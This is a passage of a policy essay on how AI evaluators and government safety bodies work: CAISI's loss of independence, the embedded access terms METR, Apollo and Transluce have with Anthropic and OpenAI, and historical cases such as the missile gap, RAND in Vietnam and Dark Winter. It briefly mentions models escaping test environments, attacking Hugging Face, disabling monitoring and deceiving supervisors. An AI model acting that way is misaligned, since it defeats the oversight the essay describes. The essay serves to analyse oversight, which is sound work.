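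Fall resigned in July after three months, the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, became acting director.

Khanna wrote to Lutnick on August 13, in a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. He asked four questions and wanted answers by September 1:

- Why had the White House removed Burns and Fall, why had CAISI taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies, and who or what justified blocking it from publishing assessments?
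- What would the department do about Kimi K3's weak safeguards, and about a report that the model had escaped from a test environment onto the internet?
- How would it measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director at CAISI?
- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The letter is a useful list of allegations, but it relies on press reports and gives contradictory accounts of Fall's departure, calling it a resignation in one passage and an ouster by the White House in another. Khanna's party also had an interest in making the administration look careless about China.

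By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

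Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both would help, since its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre might also get bad news to the president faster. But the public and Congress would have no way to check what it told him, and nobody outside could correct the White House if it misdescribed a result.

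Nobody has published a CAISI draft showing that political staff changed a finding. The evidence concerns control over the director and over publication. Either kind of control would let an administration keep an unwelcome result from Congress without changing it. The United States has also closed science advisory bodies before. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A law could make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect the centre's findings only if it also limited officials' power to dismiss the director or withhold reports.

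### Two Chinese brokers

Chinese brokers work even closer to the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which it advises. It also helps write technical standards and tests companies' AI products. The Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is part of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its founding director, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. CISS is known abroad for unofficial talks with American experts on military uses of AI.

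Zhang (2025), in *Navigating the In‐Between Space*, argues that both gain influence by connecting groups that otherwise have less contact, including officials, companies, academics and sometimes foreigners. They exert that influence in subtly different ways because they are different kinds of organization with different ties to the government.

CAICT can influence decisions more directly because it advises its own superiors, but for the same reason it would probably struggle to tell the ministry that a favoured industrial policy was dangerous. CISS has more distance from the government, but it has to satisfy both Chinese officials and foreign experts. Foreign experts value its staff because they understand what Chinese leaders think. These experts would have less reason to meet staff who strayed too far from official policy, but they would learn nothing new from staff who only repeated it.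 An American who hears a reassuring remark about AI safety at such a meeting may not know whether it was a personal opinion or a message from Beijing.

Readers can allow for this because the links to the state are public. In the cheap talk models, advice from someone with a known bias is less detailed but doesn't mislead the listener. An agency that looks independent while answering informally to the White House could mislead people more, because they wouldn't know to allow for bias in its reports.

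### How companies can limit what evaluators find

Government institutes also need permission from AI companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the American and British institutes, and to METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot does, an institute can test the model without permission. The public may therefore get franker reports on downloadable Chinese models than on the closed American models that more Americans use.

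A company can affect the result of a test by limiting the time for it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports METR's complaint that it had less time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, than it had for an earlier OpenAI model. METR expected that both models would have performed better if it had put more effort into testing them.

Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring software in one out of every 1,000 runs. An evaluator with time for 200 runs has an 18 percent chance of seeing this at least once, while an evaluator with time for 3,000 runs has a 95 percent chance. Both could report honestly, but the one with less time would usually report no attempts, and a busy official might read that as good news.

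The company can also decide which models the evaluator sees, which employees it may question and which of its staff may enter the building. Confidentiality rules determine how much of the evidence the evaluator can publish. Some of these limits have good reasons, since details of a model's training could help competitors and a description of an unfixed security flaw could help criminals. But the same rules can hide embarrassing results, and readers can't easily tell why something was deleted.

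A company would want to keep a brilliant training method secret as much as a dangerous failure, so an official can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether the evidence was alarming or merely valuable. The official therefore can't treat silence as a sign of bad news, as officials do in the model of rational disclosure described earlier.

### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had tried to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR already had access like an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

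According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

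METR published its first report under close access on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

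METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

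Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

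An official reading this report knows that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is far better than not knowing about the gap. But the official still has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR itself was unsure about. A right to redact that sounds narrow in an announcement can cover most of the important material when a report is about how a company does its research.

Redaction does not always have such a large effect. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

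### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and for failures that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar problems. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training.

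The clearest published terms are those of Apollo and Transluce. The table sets them beside METR's terms at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access like an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves the staff |
| Control over conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI may not seek redactions just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
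| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

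The November agreements also allow OpenAI to ask for publication to be delayed. The principles it published in September called for time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for other findings it could mean that a government hears about a problem only after deciding whether to act. Anthropic also has to see METR's text in advance to be able to redact it.

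An unusual restriction allows Apollo to publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and from employees who are wrong. It also gives the company a say over evidence from the people most likely to know about a hidden problem, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

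The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most to governments, because officials already know little about how developers use unreleased models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its supervisors, it could not tell the public or Congress in its report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take complaints. This is a real check on OpenAI's managers, but the committee is part of the same corporate group and does not advise the government.

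Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a ministry shouldn't count it as an independent check, as it might METR's.

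OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says it did not get this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help evaluators discover what they have overlooked. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance.

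OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. One of its managers said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The criticism still seems fair given what Altman promised, but the agreements are a clear improvement on what evaluators had before.

### What evaluators learn by getting close

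For years, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might do damage before its release, while a company is using it internally. Much also depends on whether the company's monitors work and how its staff respond to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the argument is sound.

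Closeness can also make a company's own statements more accurate. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Without access to the private report, METR could not have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

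METR had already somewhat influenced an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that a model doing AI research by itself could cause a catastrophe. METR saw five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). After its first review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. It published both versions of its review with a list of the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

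That record is valuable because closeness can also make an evaluator more sympathetic. After eleven weeks in the same office, METR's staff might come to trust Anthropic's researchers more than the evidence warrants, or they might understand the evidence better. Either would make them less critical, and readers could not tell which had happened from that change alone. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If another team could repeat METR's work at Anthropic, readers would have a better idea of how far the conclusions depended on which evaluators did the work.

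An evaluator may also soften a report because it hopes the company will invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI could read the first report before deciding how much access to give for the next. METR's experience is mildly reassuring. It complained publicly about the short time it had to test o3 in 2025, yet OpenAI took part in its joint assessment the following year. OpenAI then chose METR again in November, less than two weeks after METR had publicly reported how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and shutting it out would attract attention, while a smaller, little-known group might lose its access without anyone noticing.

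## Historical cases of threats misjudged: the missile gap, Vietnam and smallpox

In the 1950s RAND depended on the US Air Force even more than METR now depends on AI companies. The Air Force gave RAND most of its money and also the secret information its analysts used. Most advice about AI is too recent to check, but three older judgments about security threats can be checked against declassified files and later research. American experts overestimated the Soviet missile force, reported that bombing was wearing down the Viet Cong, and rehearsed a smallpox attack in which the disease spread much faster than it had in most past outbreaks.

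### An unwelcome study of bomber bases

One early RAND study shows that a dependent adviser can still give unwelcome advice. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for its bombers at the lowest cost. Albert Wohlstetter, the logician who took on the project, thought it more important to ask whether the bombers would survive long enough to take off. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to Soviet targets but were also easier for Soviet bombers to reach.

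Wohlstetter and three colleagues compared several arrangements for basing bombers by their cost and by how many bombers were likely to survive a surprise attack. They concluded that the Air Force should keep its bombers in the United States and use the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. The existing plan would have put many bombers within easy reach of a Soviet strike.

Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, was reluctant to hear this from civilians. The team gave dozens of briefings before the Air Force accepted its main recommendations in late 1953. Bruce Smith, a political scientist who wrote a book on RAND in the 1960s, considered the study a great success. The journalist and historian Fred Kaplan is more sceptical about how much it changed, partly because Strategic Air Command preferred to refuel its aircraft in the air.

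RAND's contract helped because it paid for a broad programme of research and let analysts change a question they thought was wrong. The advice also threatened a plan rather than the Air Force itself, which stood to save money and keep more of its bombers. A study concluding that the country needed fewer bombers would have tested RAND's independence more.

### The Gaither report

Wohlstetter's worry about surprise attack reached the White House in 1957. President Eisenhower's administration had set up a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND. The history *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* describes the panel's members as leading scientific, business and military experts. They worked under the government's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower soon turned into the President's Science Advisory Committee.

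The government paid for the study and chose the original question. According to War Room, a US Army War College publication, the panel was supposed to determine which way of protecting civilians gave the best value. Like Wohlstetter, who briefed them, the members widened the question to include the survival of the bombers.

The Security Resources Panel delivered *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) on November 7, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. An extract in *Gaither Report, 1957* (1957) warns that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and that American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable" to such an attack. The panel proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, much of it on fallout shelters. It also wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles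 instead of 80.

Eisenhower rejected most of the spending. But the report's conclusions leaked to the press in December, and Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused the president of letting the Soviet Union pull ahead. People began to call the expected Soviet lead the missile gap.

### Counting Soviet missiles

The numbers behind the missile gap came mainly from government intelligence offices rather than from RAND or Gaither's panel. The CIA and the military services agreed on joint forecasts, the National Intelligence Estimates, and recorded their disagreements in footnotes. One such estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, dates from early 1960. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Air Force's intelligence chief had given higher figures in November 1959. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* followed in June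 1961, and a revision from that September appears in the document collection *Proyecto Corona*.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM force in or around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Joint estimate | Perhaps 500 missiles in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| November 1959 | Air Force intelligence chief | 250 missiles, 185 of them on launchers |
| Early 1960 | Joint estimate | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers |
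| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate using new satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |

The United States had been ahead all along, and even the last figure was probably too high. Historians usually count only four operational launchers, at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

The satellite photographs came from a secret programme called Corona, which had its first success in August 1960. They didn't settle the matter at once, because finding no missiles in one area didn't rule them out in another. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only from a mission in late 1961. Until then, the Air Force could argue that the missing missiles were in parts of Siberia that nobody had photographed.

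### Why the forecasts were too high

The 1958 estimate partly described what Soviet factories could do. It said the Soviet Union had "the technical and industrial capability" to have 500 missiles, and many readers took this as a forecast that it would build them. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge and awkward to launch, so Soviet leaders chose to build very few while they waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production.

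The Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, because it would operate most of the American missiles built in response. Its intelligence officers argued for the high end of the joint range in 1960 and were still dissenting in September 1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave much lower estimates. These were closer to the truth, but they also suited the Army and Navy, so their accuracy doesn't show that the two services were disinterested.

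Rivalry between the services therefore exposed the uncertainty without resolving it. In the models of rival advisers described earlier, an official can check each adviser's facts. Here officials could not check how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they could only choose between assumptions until satellite photographs showed the number.

RAND's share of the blame for the missile gap is smaller than its reputation suggests. Its analysts warned that even a modest number of missiles could destroy bombers on the ground, which was true whatever the size of the Soviet force. But they relied heavily on Air Force intelligence, and years of work on surprise attack had made a large Soviet force seem plausible to them. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst at the time, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that when he told his colleagues the new, lower count, they found it hard to believe. The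 error seems to have come more from the shared beliefs of a small community than from a client dictating results.

Historians and officials still disagree about who was responsible. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a talking paper drafted in 1968, concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but insists that they "did not cause it". The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls them "reasonable, although erroneous". Others hold that senior officials knew the figures were far too high and let the public keep believing them. Eisenhower doubted the figures, but he lacked proof and couldn't publish the spy-plane photographs that supported him. The Gaither report's influence is also hard to judge, since Sputnik would have frightened Congress without it and Kennedy had his own reasons to attack a Republican president's record.

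### RAND's interviews with the Viet Cong

The Defense Department paid for RAND's Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project, a study of the communist-led guerrillas trying to overthrow South Vietnam's US-backed government. The department also chose the project's first question. In 1964, officials wanted to know who the Viet Cong were and why they kept fighting.

The political scientists Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell led the first phase. RAND based its report on 145 interviews with prisoners, defectors and suspects, conducted between July and December 1964. Zasloff and Donnell described a disciplined movement whose members believed in their cause and resented the government for reasons that bombing would not remove. When they briefed the Pentagon, one official reportedly said that the United States seemed to have joined the losing side.

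Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defence, then took over. He was more interested in how air attacks and other weapons affected the guerrillas, which the Air Force also wanted to know. His reports were much more hopeful, describing fighters who were tired, afraid of aircraft and less confident of winning, and villagers who often blamed the Viet Cong for drawing the bombs.

American bombing and troop numbers increased greatly in 1965, so some of the difference between the two sets of reports may have reflected a real change in the war. But the new question also made hopeful answers more likely. A prisoner asked why he joined may talk about land or corrupt officials, while one asked what he feared most will probably talk about aircraft.

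RAND's client was still the Pentagon. The title page of *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) names the office of the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs and the Pentagon's research agency. RAND was thus reporting on the progress of the war to the department that was running it.

### Gouré's audience and his critics

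Gouré's briefings became popular. He briefed generals in Saigon and senior officials in Washington, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who gave the project more money. President Johnson reportedly carried a summary of the findings in his pocket. Even if nobody asked for good news, an analyst at RAND could see that it brought in visitors and funds.

RAND sent Konrad Kellen, another analyst, to work on the interviews. *Saigon, 1965 with Malcolm Gladwell* includes a recording in which Kellen remembers Gouré as "extremely partisan" for the South Vietnamese side. Kellen read the transcripts and concluded that the Viet Cong were holding together and would not give up under pressure. Anthony Russo, who had written reports with Gouré, also turned against the war and later helped Ellsberg copy the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the war.

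RAND replaced Gouré in 1967. In 1969 six of its analysts, including Kellen and Ellsberg, publicly called for the United States to withdraw from Vietnam within a year. RAND therefore had people who could correct the error, but the officials running the war had been receiving Gouré's optimistic account for two years before RAND replaced him.

Kellen was right that the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces would not collapse, which was what Gouré's readers most needed to know. Those forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive of early 1968, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975. Gouré may still have been right that bombing lowered morale, but soldiers can be frightened and exhausted without deserting.

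Because Gouré and Kellen drew on the same interviews, their disagreement probably came from how they selected and interpreted the answers. Kellen could have been biased too. The transcripts survive, so a researcher could ask several readers who didn't know the dates or RAND's conclusions to rate each prisoner's morale. This would show whether morale fell in 1965 and how much Gouré exaggerated the fall. The sample would still be biased, since people who had surrendered or changed sides were probably less committed than those still fighting.

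The fullest history of the project is by Mai Elliott, who worked on it as an interviewer. RAND itself published her book (H-Diplo/ISSF, *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*, 2010). RAND deserves some credit for openness, but outside historians should still check the account.

There is less agreement about whether Gouré changed the war. Johnson had approved the sustained bombing of North Vietnam by early March 1965, before most of Gouré's findings existed. Fredrik Logevall's *Choosing War* argues that Johnson and his advisers escalated mainly because they feared defeat would damage the country's credibility, their party's and their own. Even Gladwell, who tells the story at length, calls the project a "minor and forgotten episode". It is more plausible that Gouré helped officials persist with the policy than that he persuaded them to adopt it.

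### The Dark Winter exercise

On June 22 and 23, 2001, a group of former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base to act out the government's response to a smallpox attack. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, conceived the exercise. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the main designers were Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a nonprofit research company. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, in Oklahoma City, paid for it.

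According to O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, the designers of the Dark Winter exercise wanted to examine the problems that leaders would face in a smallpox attack, not to estimate how likely one was. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and the players met as the National Security Council three times over a fictional two weeks.

*Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) lists the assumptions behind the smallpox exercise: attackers infected 3,000 people in three cities, each patient infected ten others, 30 percent of patients died, and the country had 12 million usable doses of vaccine. The players did not know these assumptions, so they couldn't question them.

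On the sixth day the players heard that there were 2,000 cases. By the thirteenth day there were 16,000, and the vaccine had run out. The exercise ended after their advisers told them to expect 30,000 cases in the second generation, the people infected by the first 3,000, and ten times as many in each later generation as in the one before.

### How much depended on one number

The rate of spread determined most of this. If nothing slows the disease, the number of new cases in each generation is the number in the previous one multiplied by that rate. Starting from Dark Winter's 3,000 infections, different rates give very different epidemics:

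| People infected by each patient | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 6.87 | about 21,000 | about 142,000 | about 973,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The rate of 3 comes from a model by government scientists. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) chose it in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, although it was "notably higher than most historical averages". The rate mattered more than any other variable in their model. With no intervention, doubling it increased the total number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold.

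*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) found that the rate of 2 was the median for the first generation of spread in 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. In about half of these outbreaks, the first patients each infected at most one other person. The largest outbreak had 134 cases.

These figures may be too low for an attack today, because many people in the post-war outbreaks had some immunity from vaccination and doctors usually isolated patients quickly. For a population without immunity, *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses a rate of 6.87, from an earlier estimate with a range of 4.52 to 10.1. Dark Winter's rate is at the top of that range. The Center for Health Security defends a high rate by citing European outbreaks in which patients could infect 10 to 20 others.

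Bhatnagar and colleagues found something similar in hospitals, where the median rate was 15 when doctors failed to recognize the first case and 3 when they recognized it. A rate of ten was therefore a reasonable worst case for the days before anyone noticed the attack, but much less reasonable for later generations of cases, when the whole country would be looking for smallpox.

The exercise's warning that the country needed more vaccine would have held at a lower transmission rate. Meltzer and colleagues found that past outbreaks had used a median of 2,155 doses of vaccine per case. On that basis, 12 million doses would have been enough for about 5,600 cases, but even a rate of 3 would have produced 12,000 cases by the end of the second generation. The players' impression that they could do almost nothing to stop the epidemic depended far more on the assumed rate of 10.

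Barrett also criticizes the exercise for leaving out history. Its designers drew on the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia, where 71 percent of the cases were in Kosovo, a poor province with few clinics and many unvaccinated people. The man who brought the virus home infected 11 people, but none of the 37 passengers who shared his bus. Players who knew this might have paid more attention to clinics and early diagnosis. Instead, they heard that Iraq was suspected of expanding its biological weapons programme.

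### From the exercise to the vaccination campaign

Nunn told a House hearing in July 2001 that the country's "lack of preparation is a real emergency". After the attacks of September 11, the organizers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby. According to Barrett, briefings for Cheney and the national security adviser brought support for a national vaccination campaign. In *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, however, Scahill quotes Libby as calling the briefing dramatic but saying that "we were well on this road already".

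In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating only the teams that would respond to the first smallpox cases, up to 20,000 people by their chair's estimate, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). Cheney reportedly preferred to vaccinate widely before any attack. In October the advisers recommended a larger programme, and on December 13 President Bush announced a plan that followed their new advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy*.

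The plan fell far short of its civilian targets. The first figures below come from GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, and the later ones from PBS (2003) and the National Academies:

| Group | Planned | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers, first stage | 500,000 in 30 days | About 30,000 after ten weeks, about 38,000 by August 2003, fewer than 40,000 by the end of 2004 |
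| Other health and emergency workers, second stage | Up to 10 million | The programme stalled in its first stage |
| Military personnel | 500,000 | More than 450,000 by August 2003 |

Many health workers refused the smallpox vaccine because they worried about side effects. Volunteers also had little evidence to weigh against that worry, since the government did not share the intelligence behind its fears. The Institute of Medicine reports that in June 2003 the vaccine advisers recommended stopping once the response teams had been vaccinated.

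Nobody attacked the United States with smallpox, and after the invasion of Iraq, investigators found no direct evidence that the country had kept the virus. This doesn't prove that the vaccination campaign was a mistake, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the threat never materialises. The better criticism is that officials never explained their decision. The Institute of Medicine found little information about how the highest levels of government reached it, and no explicit scientific rationale for the programme.

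Dark Winter could not have supplied that rationale, because its designers assumed an attack and showed how bad it might be. To decide whether to vaccinate millions of people beforehand, an official also needs to know how likely an attack is and how many people the vaccine will harm. A vivid worst case can easily make officials think they already know how likely an attack is.

Scientific American reported that the vaccination plan was partly based on mock scenarios and models, and described Dark Winter as the gravest of them. But D. A. Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre that helped design the exercise, opposed mass vaccination on safety grounds. So did Jerome Hauer, who had played the head of the federal emergency agency in the exercise and later worked at the health department. HuffPost's *Germ Warfare*, an opinion piece hostile to the administration, quotes Hauer as saying that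 Cheney's office pressured officials who disagreed.

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 and the approaching war with Iraq also made a smallpox attack seem more likely. Dark Winter probably influenced how officials pictured an attack, but nobody has shown that they would have chosen a smaller vaccination campaign without it.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Historians have studied the missile gap, Gouré's reports and Dark Winter closely partly because something went wrong in each. Three failures could come from an adviser who is nearly always wrong or from one who also produced a thousand sound reports that nobody remembers. The basing study has the opposite problem, because people who write about RAND like to cite it as a success.

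The choice of cases can also hide the fact that governments underestimate threats as well as exaggerate them. After exaggerating the Soviet missile force around 1960, American intelligence underestimated its growth for much of the following decade. Wohlstetter publicized these underestimates in 1974, and complaints of this kind led to Team B, a panel of outsiders who reviewed the CIA's evidence in 1976. Western governments also did not realize how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until a scientist defected in 1989.

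To measure how often expert advice was wrong, a researcher would have to choose which advice to check before knowing how it turned out. For instance, one could take every National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet weapons from 1955 to 1975 and compare each forecast that had a number and a date with Soviet records. The same method would work for RAND's reports to the Air Force, though many of them recommended policies instead of making forecasts, and recommendations would be much harder to score.

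## Historical cases of unwelcome advice: three US science advisory bodies

RAND kept its Air Force contract after advising the Air Force to move its bombers back to the United States, but other advisers have lost their funding or their jobs after disagreeing with a client. President Nixon abolished his science committee in 1973. The Pentagon twice cut ties with JASON, a group of academic scientists that reviews its technical ideas. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. All three had given unwelcome advice, though that was not always why they were closed or dropped.

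### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Eisenhower's White House had almost no independent scientific advice when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Within a month he took over a neglected advisory group from another office, according to a document in the Ford Library, and it became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its members supervised panels that included several hundred scientists. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book on scientists in politics, explains that the members gave the president and the Budget Bureau a second opinion on government agencies' sometimes self-serving proposals.

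Most members had jobs elsewhere, so they could disagree with the president without risking their careers. But the president appointed them and decided who else could read their reports. The Commerce Department has similar control over the US government's AI testing centre today.

Two disputes damaged the arrangement. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published an article in Scientific American about the weaknesses of missile defence. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* describes it as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. A year later Nixon asked Congress to pay for Safeguard, a new missile defence system, and several current and former PSAC members publicly opposed it. The Senate came within one vote of stopping the system. The argument over expert testimony led a professional society to hold an inquiry in 1971.

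The other dispute concerned a supersonic airliner that the government was helping Boeing develop. Nixon asked Garwin to lead a review, which in March 1969 advised the government to end its support. The White House kept the report secret. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate if people thought the report "highly critical" of the airliner. *Advice and Dissent* concludes that DuBridge meant to deceive Reuss. Garwin, by then a PSAC member, testified against the airliner, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1971.

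Nixon abolished PSAC in January 1973, soon after his re-election, and gave some of its duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) calls the members' public opposition an immediate reason for the decision. The members had said they were speaking as private citizens, but the public listened partly because they advised the president.

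The timing allows for other reasons. The airliner project had ended almost two years earlier, and a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union had already limited missile defences. Nixon was also cutting the number of offices that reported to him.

The critics' technical judgment has held up fairly well. Congress voted to shut down Safeguard in 1975, just as it became fully operational, and Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, never recovered its development costs. In August 1974 the president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to the White House that most people who had seriously considered the matter thought PSAC's replacement insufficient (Ford Library, 1974). The Academy also advises the government, so it was not a neutral judge, but two years later Congress created a new White House science office by law.

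Confidentiality probably made PSAC's members more candid with the president. It also meant that a member who lost an argument could only keep quiet or oppose the president in public. If the White House had published Garwin's report with a reply, Congress could have read both, and Garwin would have had less reason to testify.

### How JASON works

JASON has avoided this kind of public quarrel. Around 20 physicists founded it in 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, describes a group of 30 to 40 academics, only half of them physicists, who have top-secret clearances and meet for six weeks each summer in California.

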